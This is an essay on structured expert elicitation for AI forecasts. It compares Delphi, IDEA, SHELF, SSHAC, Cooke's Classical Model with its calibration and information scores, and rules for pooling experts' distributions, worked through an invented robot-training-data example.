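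The NRC's advice on anchoring would work well for AI. If evaluators see an early result in absolute terms, they may steer their judgments towards a number they expected or wanted. The NRC therefore suggests dividing early results by the base-case result. AI evaluators could then learn, without seeing a date, that one assumption shortens the time to full automation by a fifth. The NRC also advises evaluators not to write up their draft models in detail, because people become reluctant to change something they have worked hard on.

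Evaluators must exclude models they consider indefensible, rather than keep them at a low weight to appear inclusive. This rule would be hard to apply to AI, because a team of sceptics might exclude an intelligence explosion and a team of company researchers might exclude a long plateau. The evaluators have to give written reasons for exclusions, but this safeguard depends on the quality of the reviewers. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether a study captured the full range of defensible views. USGS likewise found that, after 12 years of practice, there was no agreed measure of success. The reviewers' approval is therefore much better evidence that the team followed the procedure than that the distribution is right.

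### Does discussion improve accuracy?

A panel can agree more without becoming more accurate, as some algebra shows. Let $x_i$ be the logarithm of expert $i$'s median and $m$ the average of these logarithms across $n$ experts. After seeing the others' answers, each expert moves towards the average but keeps a fraction $h_i$ of her original distance from it. The new average is

$$m' = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,(x_i - m).$$

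If every expert moves the same fraction of the way toward the group average, the average doesn't change. Suppose five experts give medians of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 hours, and each moves halfway to the centre on a logarithmic scale. Their answers now run from 10,000 to 40,000 hours, but the centre is still 20,000, so the group's estimate has the same error as before.

When the experts all move towards the centre, their squared errors (in logarithms) shrink on average. An experiment could therefore find that discussion made individuals more accurate even though it did not improve the group's estimate, which is the figure the forecaster will use. The group's estimate changes only if people on one side move less than people on the other. This improves the estimate if those who move less are better informed, but worsens it if they are merely more stubborn. Burgman and colleagues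 found that status barely predicted accuracy, so it is a poor guide to who is better informed.

Hanea and colleagues report that in a few sets of IDEA data, experts stayed close to their first answers and moved only when they heard good reasons. This is roughly the behaviour that would make discussion useful, and they conclude that discussion usually improved the group's judgment. Hemming and colleagues cite work connected with a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which adding a discussion to Delphi improved accuracy. For SHELF, Hanea and colleagues cite one study in which the experts' agreed answer was better than any of their initial ones, but it had only three experts, far too few to settle the matter.

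In an example from the guide by Hemming and colleagues, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. The average best guess was 10.16 before discussion and 0.32 after it, while the true figure was 0.14. Only three experts changed their answers. All but one of the panel's first guesses were 0.50 or below, so a single outlier caused nearly all of the initial error. Using the median of the first guesses would have achieved most of the improvement without discussion, because it could have been wrong by no more than 0.36.

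Feedback without discussion can also make a good answer worse, as it did for the one Opus persona that had read Lorenz and Fritz's ransom question correctly. People may be less compliant than language models, but a human expert who sees only that she is an outlier faces the same pressure. In a conversation, she could ask the others how they read the question.

On this evidence, discussion is most useful for catching misreadings and bringing out facts that only some of the panel know. There is much less reason to expect it to help when everyone has read the question correctly and knows the same literature. There are too few data to estimate the typical gain.

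### Signs of a badly run panel

The clearest warning sign is that estimates converge without new arguments. To detect this, organisers need to keep the first answers and ask everyone who revises to explain why. An expert who had forgotten that older boilers have no isolation valves has a good reason to revise, but being rather high compared with the others is not a good reason.

Dropouts can also make the panel appear to converge when nobody has changed her mind. If the experts who answered 5,000 and 80,000 hours leave after the first round, the remaining answers run from 10,000 to 40,000, the same range as when all five experts moved halfway. The organisers should therefore compare the two rounds using only people who answered both, and find out why the others left.

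A dominant speaker pulls the panel towards their own first answer. If the other four experts had moved halfway towards the one at 80,000 hours, and she had not moved, the centre would have doubled to 40,000. The notes may show that she spoke first or longest, or that nobody challenged her. A facilitator can reduce the risk by asking senior people to speak last and someone else to make the best case for a low figure. If the panel has already shifted, a private second round lets people shift back. SHELF has no such round after the group agrees, so its facilitator has to notice the problem during the meeting.

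Intervals that narrow after discussion are harder to interpret. Suppose each of the five experts has a lognormal distribution and is 90 per cent sure that the truth lies within a factor of ten of her median. Averaging their distributions with equal weights gives a 90 per cent interval from about 1,200 to 330,000 hours. If they all settle on a median of 20,000 hours and keep the factor of ten, the interval narrows to between 2,000 and 200,000. If agreement also makes them more confident, and each reduces her factor to five, the interval becomes 4,000 to 100,000, and the upper limit has fallen by more than two thirds from its original value. This narrowing would be reasonable if someone had produced a new learning curve for a similar robot, or if the experts had originally been answering different questions. Otherwise the forecaster should use the wider interval from before the discussion.

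A failing SSHAC study may look different, because its evaluators are supposed to agree on a description of how other people disagree. Warning signs include reviewers who join only at the end, evaluators who never meet the proponents of an unpopular model, and exclusions without a written reason. The NRC also warns that published models may not cover the full range of possibilities. That seems likely for AI, because several prominent forecasts share the same guess about training computation.

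### Choosing a procedure

| Procedure | Panel | Time | Cost | Error it guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Can exceed ten | Three to four months for three rounds | Low | Deference to dominant people | Misreadings can survive |
| IDEA | Usually 4–10; the guide suggests 10–20 | Two to six weeks, after two weeks to four months of preparation | Low online, higher with a workshop | Misread questions and pressure to agree | Busy experts may skip the discussion |
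| SHELF | Usually 4–10, but works with fewer | A workshop, plus preparation and training | Moderate | Poorly stated uncertainty and averages that ignore arguments | Agreement can hide uncertainty |
| SSHAC | From about two evaluators to 25 or more | Four years for one Level 4 study; much less at low levels | Moderate to very high | Mistaking one group's views for the field's | Nobody can test whether it succeeded |

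SHELF is the best choice for a small pool of experts. With three or four people, one odd answer can dominate an average, but a SHELF facilitator can examine the reasons for it. Soares and colleagues also suggest SHELF where evidence is scarce. The organisers should publish each expert's private distribution next to the agreed one, so readers can see how much disagreement the group resolved.

A SSHAC Level 2 study suits confidential data. A few evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, interview company staff one at a time and publish a distribution without the underlying evidence. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic was similar, with outsiders examining internal evidence and publishing a judgment. The NRC expects documentation detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the analysis. That would be impossible here, so at least some of the reviewers need the same access as the evaluators.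 If the companies refuse access, the organisers can use Delphi instead, because staff can give anonymous estimates without defending them in a meeting. The organisers should then report the staff's first answers separately, since experts who can't explain their evidence may move their estimates towards those of panel members who know less. Anonymity also offers little protection if the panel has only one person from each company.

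For a quantity that changes within months, organisers should use IDEA, run online with a standing panel and pre-tested questions. At the growth rate in Kokotajlo's median estimates, a coding speed-up of 2 would grow to about 2.2 during a six-week elicitation and 2.7 during a four-month Delphi, so every question has to specify the date at which the speed-up applies. The organisers should also record any major model release between rounds. Otherwise they can't tell whether the discussion or the news led experts to revise their answers.

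## Testing experts on questions with known answers

Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and SSHAC rely on experts to correct one another, whereas Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their scores on calibration questions. The model is named after classical statistics because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and tests how well the data support it.

### The calibration score

An expert's 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles divide the possible values into four bins: below the 5 per cent quantile, from there up to the median, from the median up to the 95 per cent quantile, and above that. If an expert's probabilities are right, in the long run 5 per cent of true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45 per cent in each of the middle bins and 5 per cent in the highest. The analyst finds the share that actually fell in each bin and measures the mismatch by relative entropy,

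$$I(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}, \qquad p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05),$$

where $s_k$ is the observed share in bin $k$. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. Relative entropy is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and grows as they diverge.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will rarely match the expected shares over a handful of questions, so the score has to allow for luck. If the expert's probabilities are right and the $N$ questions are independent, $2N\,I(s,p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value:

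$$\text{Cal} = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N\,I(s,p)\right).$$

The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert's shares would differ from the expected shares by at least this much. A score near zero means luck is a poor explanation for the mismatch. Cooke now prefers the term "statistical accuracy", because engineers take "calibration" to mean adjusting an instrument.

Suppose three invented experts, A, B and C, each answer ten calibration questions about how much data existing robots needed. For A, one true value falls in the lowest bin, four in each middle bin and one in the highest. Then

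$$2N\,I = 20\left(0.2 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.45}\right) \approx 0.89,$$

and her calibration score is 0.83. B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values fall outside her 90 per cent intervals. Her statistic is 15.0 and her score is 0.0018. C's counts are 0, 5, 4 and 1, which give a statistic of 1.50 and a score of 0.68.

A has the highest score possible with ten questions. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions, because a perfect match with only ten would need half a true value in each outer bin.

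Small differences between good scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts who give identical intervals for ten questions and differ only in four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. That expert scores only 0.39, because a true value equal to the median counts towards the bin below it, which makes her counts 1, 6, 2 and 1. The other expert scores 0.83 despite less accurate medians. The chi-square distribution is also a rough approximation with only ten questions. A very low score like B's is much stronger evidence.

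### The information score

An expert could earn a good calibration score with very wide intervals, so the Classical Model also rewards precision. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers every quantile the panel gave, plus the true value if it is known, and usually extends it by 10 per cent at each end. The information score compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly over that range:

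$$\text{Inf} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the fraction of the background range that the expert's bin $k$ covers. The analyst averages this over the questions.

Hanea and Nane give examples for a percentage, with a background range of 0 to 100. An expert with quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14, so halving the interval roughly doubles the score. A third expert, with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75, scores 1.15 even though her interval is three times as wide as the second expert's, because she concentrates 45 per cent of her probability between 15 and 17.

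The choice of background matters for quantities such as hours of robot data. If one panellist's upper quantile is 50 million hours, a colleague whose interval runs from 3,000 to 400,000 hours will seem extremely precise on a linear scale, although her upper limit is more than 100 times her lower one. Hanea and Nane recommend a background that is uniform on a logarithmic scale when the panel's answers span more than four orders of magnitude. With either background, an expert's information score depends partly on her colleagues' answers, so scores from different panels aren't strictly comparable.

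### The cutoff and the weights

The analyst multiplies the two scores and gives each expert a weight in proportion to the product, except that anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff $\alpha$ gets zero:

$$w_i \propto \begin{cases} \text{Cal}_i \times \text{Inf}_i & \text{if } \text{Cal}_i \geq \alpha, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The table gives the three invented experts' weights with no cutoff.

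| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 60% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.2 | 0.004 | 0.3% |
| C | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 40% |

B is the most precise of the three but receives almost no weight. To match A's weight, she would need an information score of about 460. Hanea and Nane plotted the scores of 322 real experts, and the highest information score was 3.81. Within a panel, calibration scores usually vary by several orders of magnitude and information scores by a factor of about three, so narrow intervals cannot make up for bad calibration.

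The cutoff encourages honesty. Without it, the product of the two scores would not ensure that experts can expect their best score, in the long run, by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine the cutoff's value. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three choices: a value low enough to include everyone, a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or whatever value gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. A threshold of 0.05 would remove B, and any value between 0.68 and 0.83 would leave only A.

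Choosing the cutoff by the combined distribution's score often gives one expert all the weight, as it did in 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. Analysts can also recalculate the information score for each question, so that an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question counts for less on that question. This variant still gave one expert all the weight in 13 studies.

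Experts who get zero weight may feel excluded. Hanea and Nane reply that other experts have usually contributed the same knowledge, and that everyone's answers help to set the background range. In one study of ice sheets, removing an expert with zero weight lowered the combined distribution's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Still, an expert with zero weight has almost no effect on the final estimate, even if they have a good reason to expect a high data requirement.

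The Great Lakes study from the first section shows what the weights can change. Its nine experts had calibration scores from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Equal weights gave a combined distribution with a score of 0.04. Performance weights used only two experts and gave a score of 0.93, the highest possible with 13 questions. The two methods gave similar medians for the target questions, but the equal-weight intervals were on average 34 per cent wider.

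### Do the weights help?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts in these studies had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001, which left plenty of room for performance weights to improve on equal weights. Performance weights scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 32 of the 33 studies. In Cooke's 2022 update, the count was 53 of 58.

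These results are in-sample, meaning they come from the same questions used to set the weights, so they favour performance weights. Robert Clemen raised this problem in 2008 and tried a fairer test. He left out one question, calculated the weights from the others, used them to predict the missing answer, and repeated this for each question. Performance weights won in only 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If they had an even chance of winning each study, they would win at least 9 about 21 per cent of the time.

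Cooke objected that leaving out one question puts performance weights at a disadvantage. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013), he imagines two experts who predict coin tosses. One gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well and deserve equal weights, so their combined probability of heads is 0.5. But if the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The combined probability of heads rises to

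$$\tfrac{4}{5} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{5} \times 0.2 = 0.68,$$

and the analyst then tests this forecast on the missing tail, to which it gives a probability of only 0.32. The same happens in reverse with each of the heads. Over all ten tosses, the performance-weighted forecast looks about a hundred times worse than the equal-weighted one, though the two should tie on new tosses.

The bias is real, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight just before the test on that question. But the example is extreme, with two opposite experts and a perfectly balanced record. Other researchers who left out one question at a time had mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Lin and Cheng's figures also differed from those of the standard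 software, for reasons nobody has fully explained.

Holding back more questions reduces this bias. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the probability of that result would be about 0.001. The same test on 49 studies produced the 42 wins mentioned in the first section.

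However, the result depends on how the analyst divides the questions. When 20 to 40 per cent of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in only 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could easily be chance. In 2013 Cooke had recommended using fewer than half. Colson and Cooke chose 80 per cent because weights based on a few questions are unstable and don't resemble the weights used in the original studies. That reason is sensible, but using 80 per cent leaves only two questions for each test in a typical ten-question study. When they averaged over every possible division, performance weights did better in 23 of the 33 studies. Adding 40 older studies brought the total to 54 of 73. The advantage is probably real, since it remains in this broader count, though equal weights did better in about one study in four.

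Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and informativeness because their distributions were more informative. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that on the held-back questions in the 49 studies, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 and equal weights had 0.54. Both calibration scores are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. A forecaster who mainly wants an interval that contains the truth therefore has little reason to prefer performance weights. They are more useful when the equal-weight interval is too wide to help, as it might be if it put a data requirement anywhere between 1,000 and 10 million hours.

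Performance weights may also improve the central estimate. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tested every possible division of the questions in 62 studies, which produced 75 million predictions. According to Colson and Cooke, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74 per cent of the predictions. Because the predictions overlap heavily, the evidence is closer to that of 62 independent trials than 75 million.

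How much performance weights help depends mostly on the best expert. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found that where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights typically had 2.1 times the combined score of equal weights on held-back questions. Where it was lower, the ratio was only 1.2. About a fifth of the 33 studies had no expert with a score above 0.05. In a Spanish study of antimicrobial resistance included in Cooke's update, the combined distribution of five experts had a calibration score of 0.00001 under equal weights and 0.00004 under performance weights, both very poor.

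Cooke designed the method and co-wrote most of the favourable reviews. Independent teams could check them, because the data are public.

### Are the differences between experts only chance?

In a panel of ten equally skilled experts, somebody will still have the highest score, and giving that person most of the weight would reward luck. The shuffling test described earlier, which reassigns the panel's answers to imaginary experts, is evidence that luck alone doesn't explain the differences in experts' scores. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than the averages of most of its shuffled versions. Cooke and colleagues combined the results and calculated a probability of about 3 in a trillion that chance alone would produce such high averages. They estimated that chance might still explain the differences within about a fifth of the panels. For the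 58 studies in his 2022 update, Cooke estimated the share at between a fifth and a quarter.

The worst scores were harder to reproduce with shuffled panels than the best ones. The evidence that some experts are consistently bad is therefore stronger than the evidence that the top scorer is consistently the best. This favours a low cutoff, which would remove experts like B and keep both A and C, over a high one that keeps only A.

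Cooke and colleagues argue that equal weights can be as good as performance weights only if the differences between experts are random, but this doesn't follow. Real differences could be too hard to measure with ten questions, and weights based on noisy scores could do worse than a plain average. The shuffling test shows that the differences are not just random, but the tests on held-back questions are better evidence of whether the weights capture them well enough to improve on equal weights.

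### The problem of few questions

Cooke simulated how often a short test would give the wrong result. He compared a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90 per cent intervals contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time, like the roboticist's in the first section. On five questions, the overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24 per cent of the time. On ten questions this falls to 14 per cent, but she has a 46 per cent chance of scoring at least 0.05, the usual threshold for passing. It takes about 20 questions to reliably distinguish severe overconfidence from good calibration. Even 50 questions are too few to detect milder overconfidence, in which 90 per cent intervals contain the truth 80 per cent of the time.

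A single answer can also change the weights a lot. If one of the true values in A's second bin had been slightly lower, just below her 5 per cent quantile, her counts would have been 2, 3, 4 and 1, and her calibration score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.83. Her weight would have fallen from 60 to 36 per cent, and C's would have risen from 40 to 63 per cent.

Real weights can be even less stable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100 per cent depending on the set. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

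They defend short tests on the grounds that experts on real panels differ enormously in calibration. In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions are enough to detect a gap of that size, but not to choose between A and C. The usual advice has been to ask eight to ten calibration questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 target questions. That would use up most of the 15 to 20 questions that Hemming and colleagues allow for a day.

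### Does the skill carry over to target questions?

None of these tests involves the target questions, as O'Hagan objected. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the targets if something specific to the calibration questions caused the differences in scores. For example, a roboticist who had worked on several of the projects behind the calibration questions would score well on the questions about those projects, including any that the analyst held back, without knowing more than her colleagues about boilers.

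Organisers can make the assumption more plausible by choosing calibration questions close to the targets. Hanea and Nane most recommend questions about the same subject whose answers will become known soon after the elicitation. Their last resort is past data from a neighbouring subject. In one of their examples, experts had to estimate a parasite's effect on an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect, so there were no data. The organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. For the boiler robot, similar questions might cover other repairs by the same robot.

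The form of the question also matters. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between those quantities. A good score on questions about hours of data is therefore weak evidence that an expert can judge a transfer rate, unless the organisers also ask about the transfer rate in hours.

It may help to divide an expert's skill into two parts, knowledge of the subject and a sense of how wide an interval to give. Scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict performance in an expert's own field, which suggests that the sense of width doesn't carry over very far between subjects, even though it concerns the expert's own uncertainty. Nobody has measured how quickly this carryover declines as the calibration questions become less related to the target questions.

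If the skill doesn't carry over at all, performance weights make the forecast less accurate by ignoring most of the panel. In the earlier example, ten equally accurate experts whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 were equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. If a high cutoff leaves only one of them, the expected squared error is 2.7 times that of the full panel. If it leaves two, with weights of 60 and 40 per cent, the error is 1.8 times as large. The forecaster can run the model with equal weights and with performance weights to see how much the forecast depends on the assumption that skill carries over.

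## Combining the experts' answers

The weights in the Classical Model determine how much each expert counts, but the analyst still needs a pooling rule to combine their distributions into one. Suppose the three experts who took the calibration test now estimate how many hours of recordings the boiler robot needs. A gives 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours. B, who was badly overconfident on the calibration questions, gives 3,000, 5,000 and 9,000. C gives 2,000, 30,000 and 450,000.

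### Pooling rules

The **linear pool** averages probabilities. For any number of hours $x$, the analyst takes each expert's probability $F_i(x)$ that the requirement is at most $x$, and calculates

$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i F_i(x),$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to one. A sees a 5 per cent chance that the robot needs more than 100,000 hours, C's distribution implies 23 per cent and B's practically zero. With equal weights, the pooled chance is 9 per cent.

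**Quantile averaging** averages the experts' 5 per cent quantiles, then their medians, then their 95 per cent quantiles. When the answers span several orders of magnitude, averaging their logarithms makes sense. The pooled 95 per cent quantile is then $(100 \times 9 \times 450)^{1/3} \approx 74$ thousand hours.

The **geometric pool** multiplies the heights of the experts' probability curves, $f_i(x)$, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one:

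$$f(x) \propto \prod_i f_i(x)^{w_i}.$$

If one expert's curve is close to zero at some value, the product is close to zero there too, whatever the others think.

The analyst can also take the median of the experts' values at each quantile. Taylor and Meng (2023) note in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that taking the median of the experts' probabilities gives the same distribution.

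The table shows the results in thousands of hours. The calculations use lognormal curves for A and C, and two lognormal halves joined at the median for B.

| Rule | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1.8 | 7.5 | 190 |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 1.2 | 15 | 230 |
| Quantile average, log scale | 1.8 | 11 | 74 |
| Quantile average, ordinary scale | 2 | 15 | 186 |
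| Geometric pool, equal weights | 2.4 | 5.7 | 15 |
| Median | 2 | 10 | 100 |

A negotiated consensus, as in SHELF, isn't in the table because it depends on the discussion as well as on the experts' quantiles.

### Why the upper ends differ

The linear pool includes disagreement between experts in its uncertainty. Its variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. Quantile averaging leaves out the second term. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) points out that the spread of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If C's figures were all a hundred times higher, the log-scale average would rise by a factor of 4.6, but its 95 per cent quantile would still be about 41 times its 5 per cent quantile. The linear pool's 90 per cent interval would stretch from about 2,300 hours to more than 16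 million hours.

On the ordinary scale, C's 450,000 hours dominates the average of the upper quantiles. The result is close to the linear pool's upper end only by coincidence. Of these formulas, only quantile averaging depends on the choice of scale.

The geometric pool is mostly determined by B's curve, because it falls almost to zero outside a narrow range. The pool gives a chance of about one in two million that the robot needs more than 100,000 hours. B's answer therefore outweighs those of both her colleagues, although her calibration score was by far the worst. Performance weighting gives her answer almost no weight, which is why the performance-weighted linear pool has twice the median of the equal-weight linear pool.

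The choice of method matters more for some forecasts than for others. Suppose the project fails if the robot needs more than 200,000 hours. The chance of failure is 4.7 per cent under the equal-weight linear pool and 0.6 per cent under the log-scale quantile average. The expected number of hours, which determines the expected cost, is about 49,000 under the first and 22,000 under the second. But if the laboratory's stock of recordings doubles every year and the forecast is a date, the two upper ends are only 1.4 years apart. All the figures beyond the 95 per cent quantiles also depend on the fitted curves.

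### Evidence on calibration and sharpness

Cooke compared three rules on the calibration questions from 49 expert panels, using the information score to measure sharpness.

| Rule | Average calibration score | Average information score | Panels where the pool failed a 5% test | Panels where it failed a 0.1% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, performance weights | 0.54 | 1.01 | 3 | 1 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.31 | 0.49 | 2 | 1 |
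| Quantile average | 0.16 | 1.03 | 28 | 15 |

The performance-weighted scores were calculated on the same questions used to set the weights, which inflates them, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two unweighted rules. Quantile averages were about twice as informative as equal-weight pools, but they were overconfident in more than half of the studies.

The linear pool also gave better central estimates than a plain average of the experts' medians. The typical error was 43 per cent of the true value for the pool's median and 63 per cent for the average. However, Cooke's formula averages the quantiles themselves, and averaging their logarithms would be less sensitive to one very large answer.

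Other fields have produced different results. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler used professional forecasts of growth and inflation, and their results favoured quantile averaging. Taylor and Meng cite two studies of electricity prices in which the linear pool was more accurate, another in which quantile averaging was more accurate, and a study of wave heights in which the two methods were about equally accurate. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, cites work by Busetti in which quantile averaging beat both the linear and the geometric pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

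The calibration of the individual forecasts probably explains much of this. A linear pool of well-calibrated distributions is too wide unless the distributions are identical. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* uses quantile averaging for this reason, because its weather models were already well calibrated. When forecasters are overconfident, however, the extra width offsets some of their error. Most experts on Cooke's panels were poorly calibrated, so a panel on AI parameters will probably need the extra width.

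One strange answer can also make a linear pool too wide. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, tested a trimmed version, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before averaging the rest. In weeks when the assumptions behind the projections roughly held, its 95 per cent intervals for case numbers contained the truth 79 per cent of the time, which is well short of 95 per cent but above the 40 per cent for a typical single model. The trimmed pool also did better than the untrimmed pool and a median of the models' quantiles.

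Trimming makes sense for a panel of ten, but on a panel of three it leaves only the median. C could then raise her upper quantile from 450,000 hours to 45 million without changing the result. This helps if C has misread the question, but hurts if she is the only one who knows how awkward old boilers are.

Taylor and Meng propose angular averaging, a compromise between the linear pool and quantile averaging. The analyst plots the experts' cumulative curves and averages the points where a sloping line crosses them. A vertical line would give the linear pool and a horizontal one the quantile average. The analyst uses past data to choose the best angle, so the method is of little use to a panel meeting for the first time.

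There is hardly any comparable evidence on negotiated consensus. Hanea and colleagues point out that analysts can't cross-validate this method, because they can't leave out a question and recalculate what the group would have agreed on.

The linear pool seems the best default for an AI data requirement. A forecaster who uses quantile averaging should have a reason to think the experts' disagreement is mostly noise.

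### Shared information

Suppose two of C's former students join the panel and give the same answers as she does, because they learned everything they know about boilers from her. The median of the equal-weight linear pool rises from 7,500 to 13,000 hours and the upper end from 190,000 to 300,000, although nobody has added any information. The simplest remedy is to divide one expert's weight among the three. In practice the overlap is partial and hard to measure, so organisers should at least ask experts which studies and data they relied on.

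Shared information also matters when organisers ask for the probability of an event, such as whether the robot will ever reach the required success rate. Suppose the three original experts say 70, 80 and 90 per cent. If they all relied on the same evidence, an average of 80 per cent is reasonable. But if each had separate evidence, and each would have said 50 per cent without it, the analyst should multiply their odds:

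$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 84,$$

which is a probability of about 99 per cent. Each expert stopped short of certainty because she didn't know what the other two knew.

Extremizing means moving an average probability closer to 0 or 1. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) describe earlier versions as ad hoc and derive the best amount of extremizing from how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The less it overlaps, the further the average should move.

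The combined probability also depends on what the experts believed before seeing their own evidence. If they would have said 90 per cent, then 70 and 80 per cent reflect bad news. The analyst has to divide the combined odds by $9^2$, because each expert's answer includes the same starting odds of 9 to 1, which should count only once. The odds fall to 1.04 and the probability to 51 per cent, so pushing the average towards 100 per cent would have been a serious mistake.

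The same argument applies to quantities. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that weighted averages of forecasts stay too close to the general average when the forecasters have different information. If similar robots typically need 10,000 hours, and three experts with separate evidence each estimate 20,000 for this one, the combined estimate should be higher than 20,000.

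Researchers who forecast AI mostly read the same papers and follow the same model releases, which is a reason to extremize their combined forecast very little. The case for extremizing is even weaker after a panel has spent a day exchanging evidence. Without calibration questions to set the amount, the safest choice is not to extremize at all.

### Rival theories

B and C may disagree because they hold different theories. Perhaps B thinks that skills from other household repairs carry over to boilers, and C thinks that every old boiler is nearly a new problem. The log-scale quantile average has a median of about 11,000 hours, which is above B's 95 per cent quantile and just over a third of C's median, so it doesn't describe what either of them expects.

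In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) simulated this situation with epidemic models. Some models assumed that immunity lasts and others that it fades. If it lasts, a population of 1,000 has at most 1,000 infections in a year. If it fades, the disease may die out after one wave or cause 1,500 to 2,000 infections. The linear pool kept both clusters of outcomes, whereas the quantile average moved the upper cluster to between 1,000 and 1,500. The linear pool scored better on 84 per cent of the simulated outcomes.

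For the height of the epidemic's peak, which depended mainly on how easily the disease spread, quantile averaging instead scored better on 54 per cent of outcomes, and on 71 per cent when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. Howerton and colleagues conclude that, without data to test the rules, the choice should depend on whether the disagreement reflects rival hypotheses, which suit the linear pool, or noisy estimates of the same thing, which suit quantile averaging.

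Even a linear pool doesn't show which theory produced which part of the distribution. Hanea and colleagues cite Granger Morgan's argument for sometimes giving decision-makers separate estimates, and they list when not to combine as an open research question. For the boiler robot, the forecaster could run the model once under each theory. The laboratory would then see that an early test of transfer from washing machines to boilers could show which forecast to believe.

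A survey can separate theories by asking conditional questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The median forecast for annual growth was 2.5 per cent in every group. The economists' forecasts were fairly tightly clustered, but they spread out much more when the question assumed rapid AI progress. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, not about how soon it would arrive. Disagreement was also larger within groups than between them, so reporting a separate median for each type of employer may not separate the theories.

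### Uncertainty without a single probability

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, objects to single probabilities for a different reason. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that they don't distinguish randomness from ignorance. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three unknown faces. Based on the visible faces alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one face in six definitely has a star, so the "Belief" in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. Four faces could have one, so its "Plausibility", which is what remains after removing the evidence against it, is 4/6.

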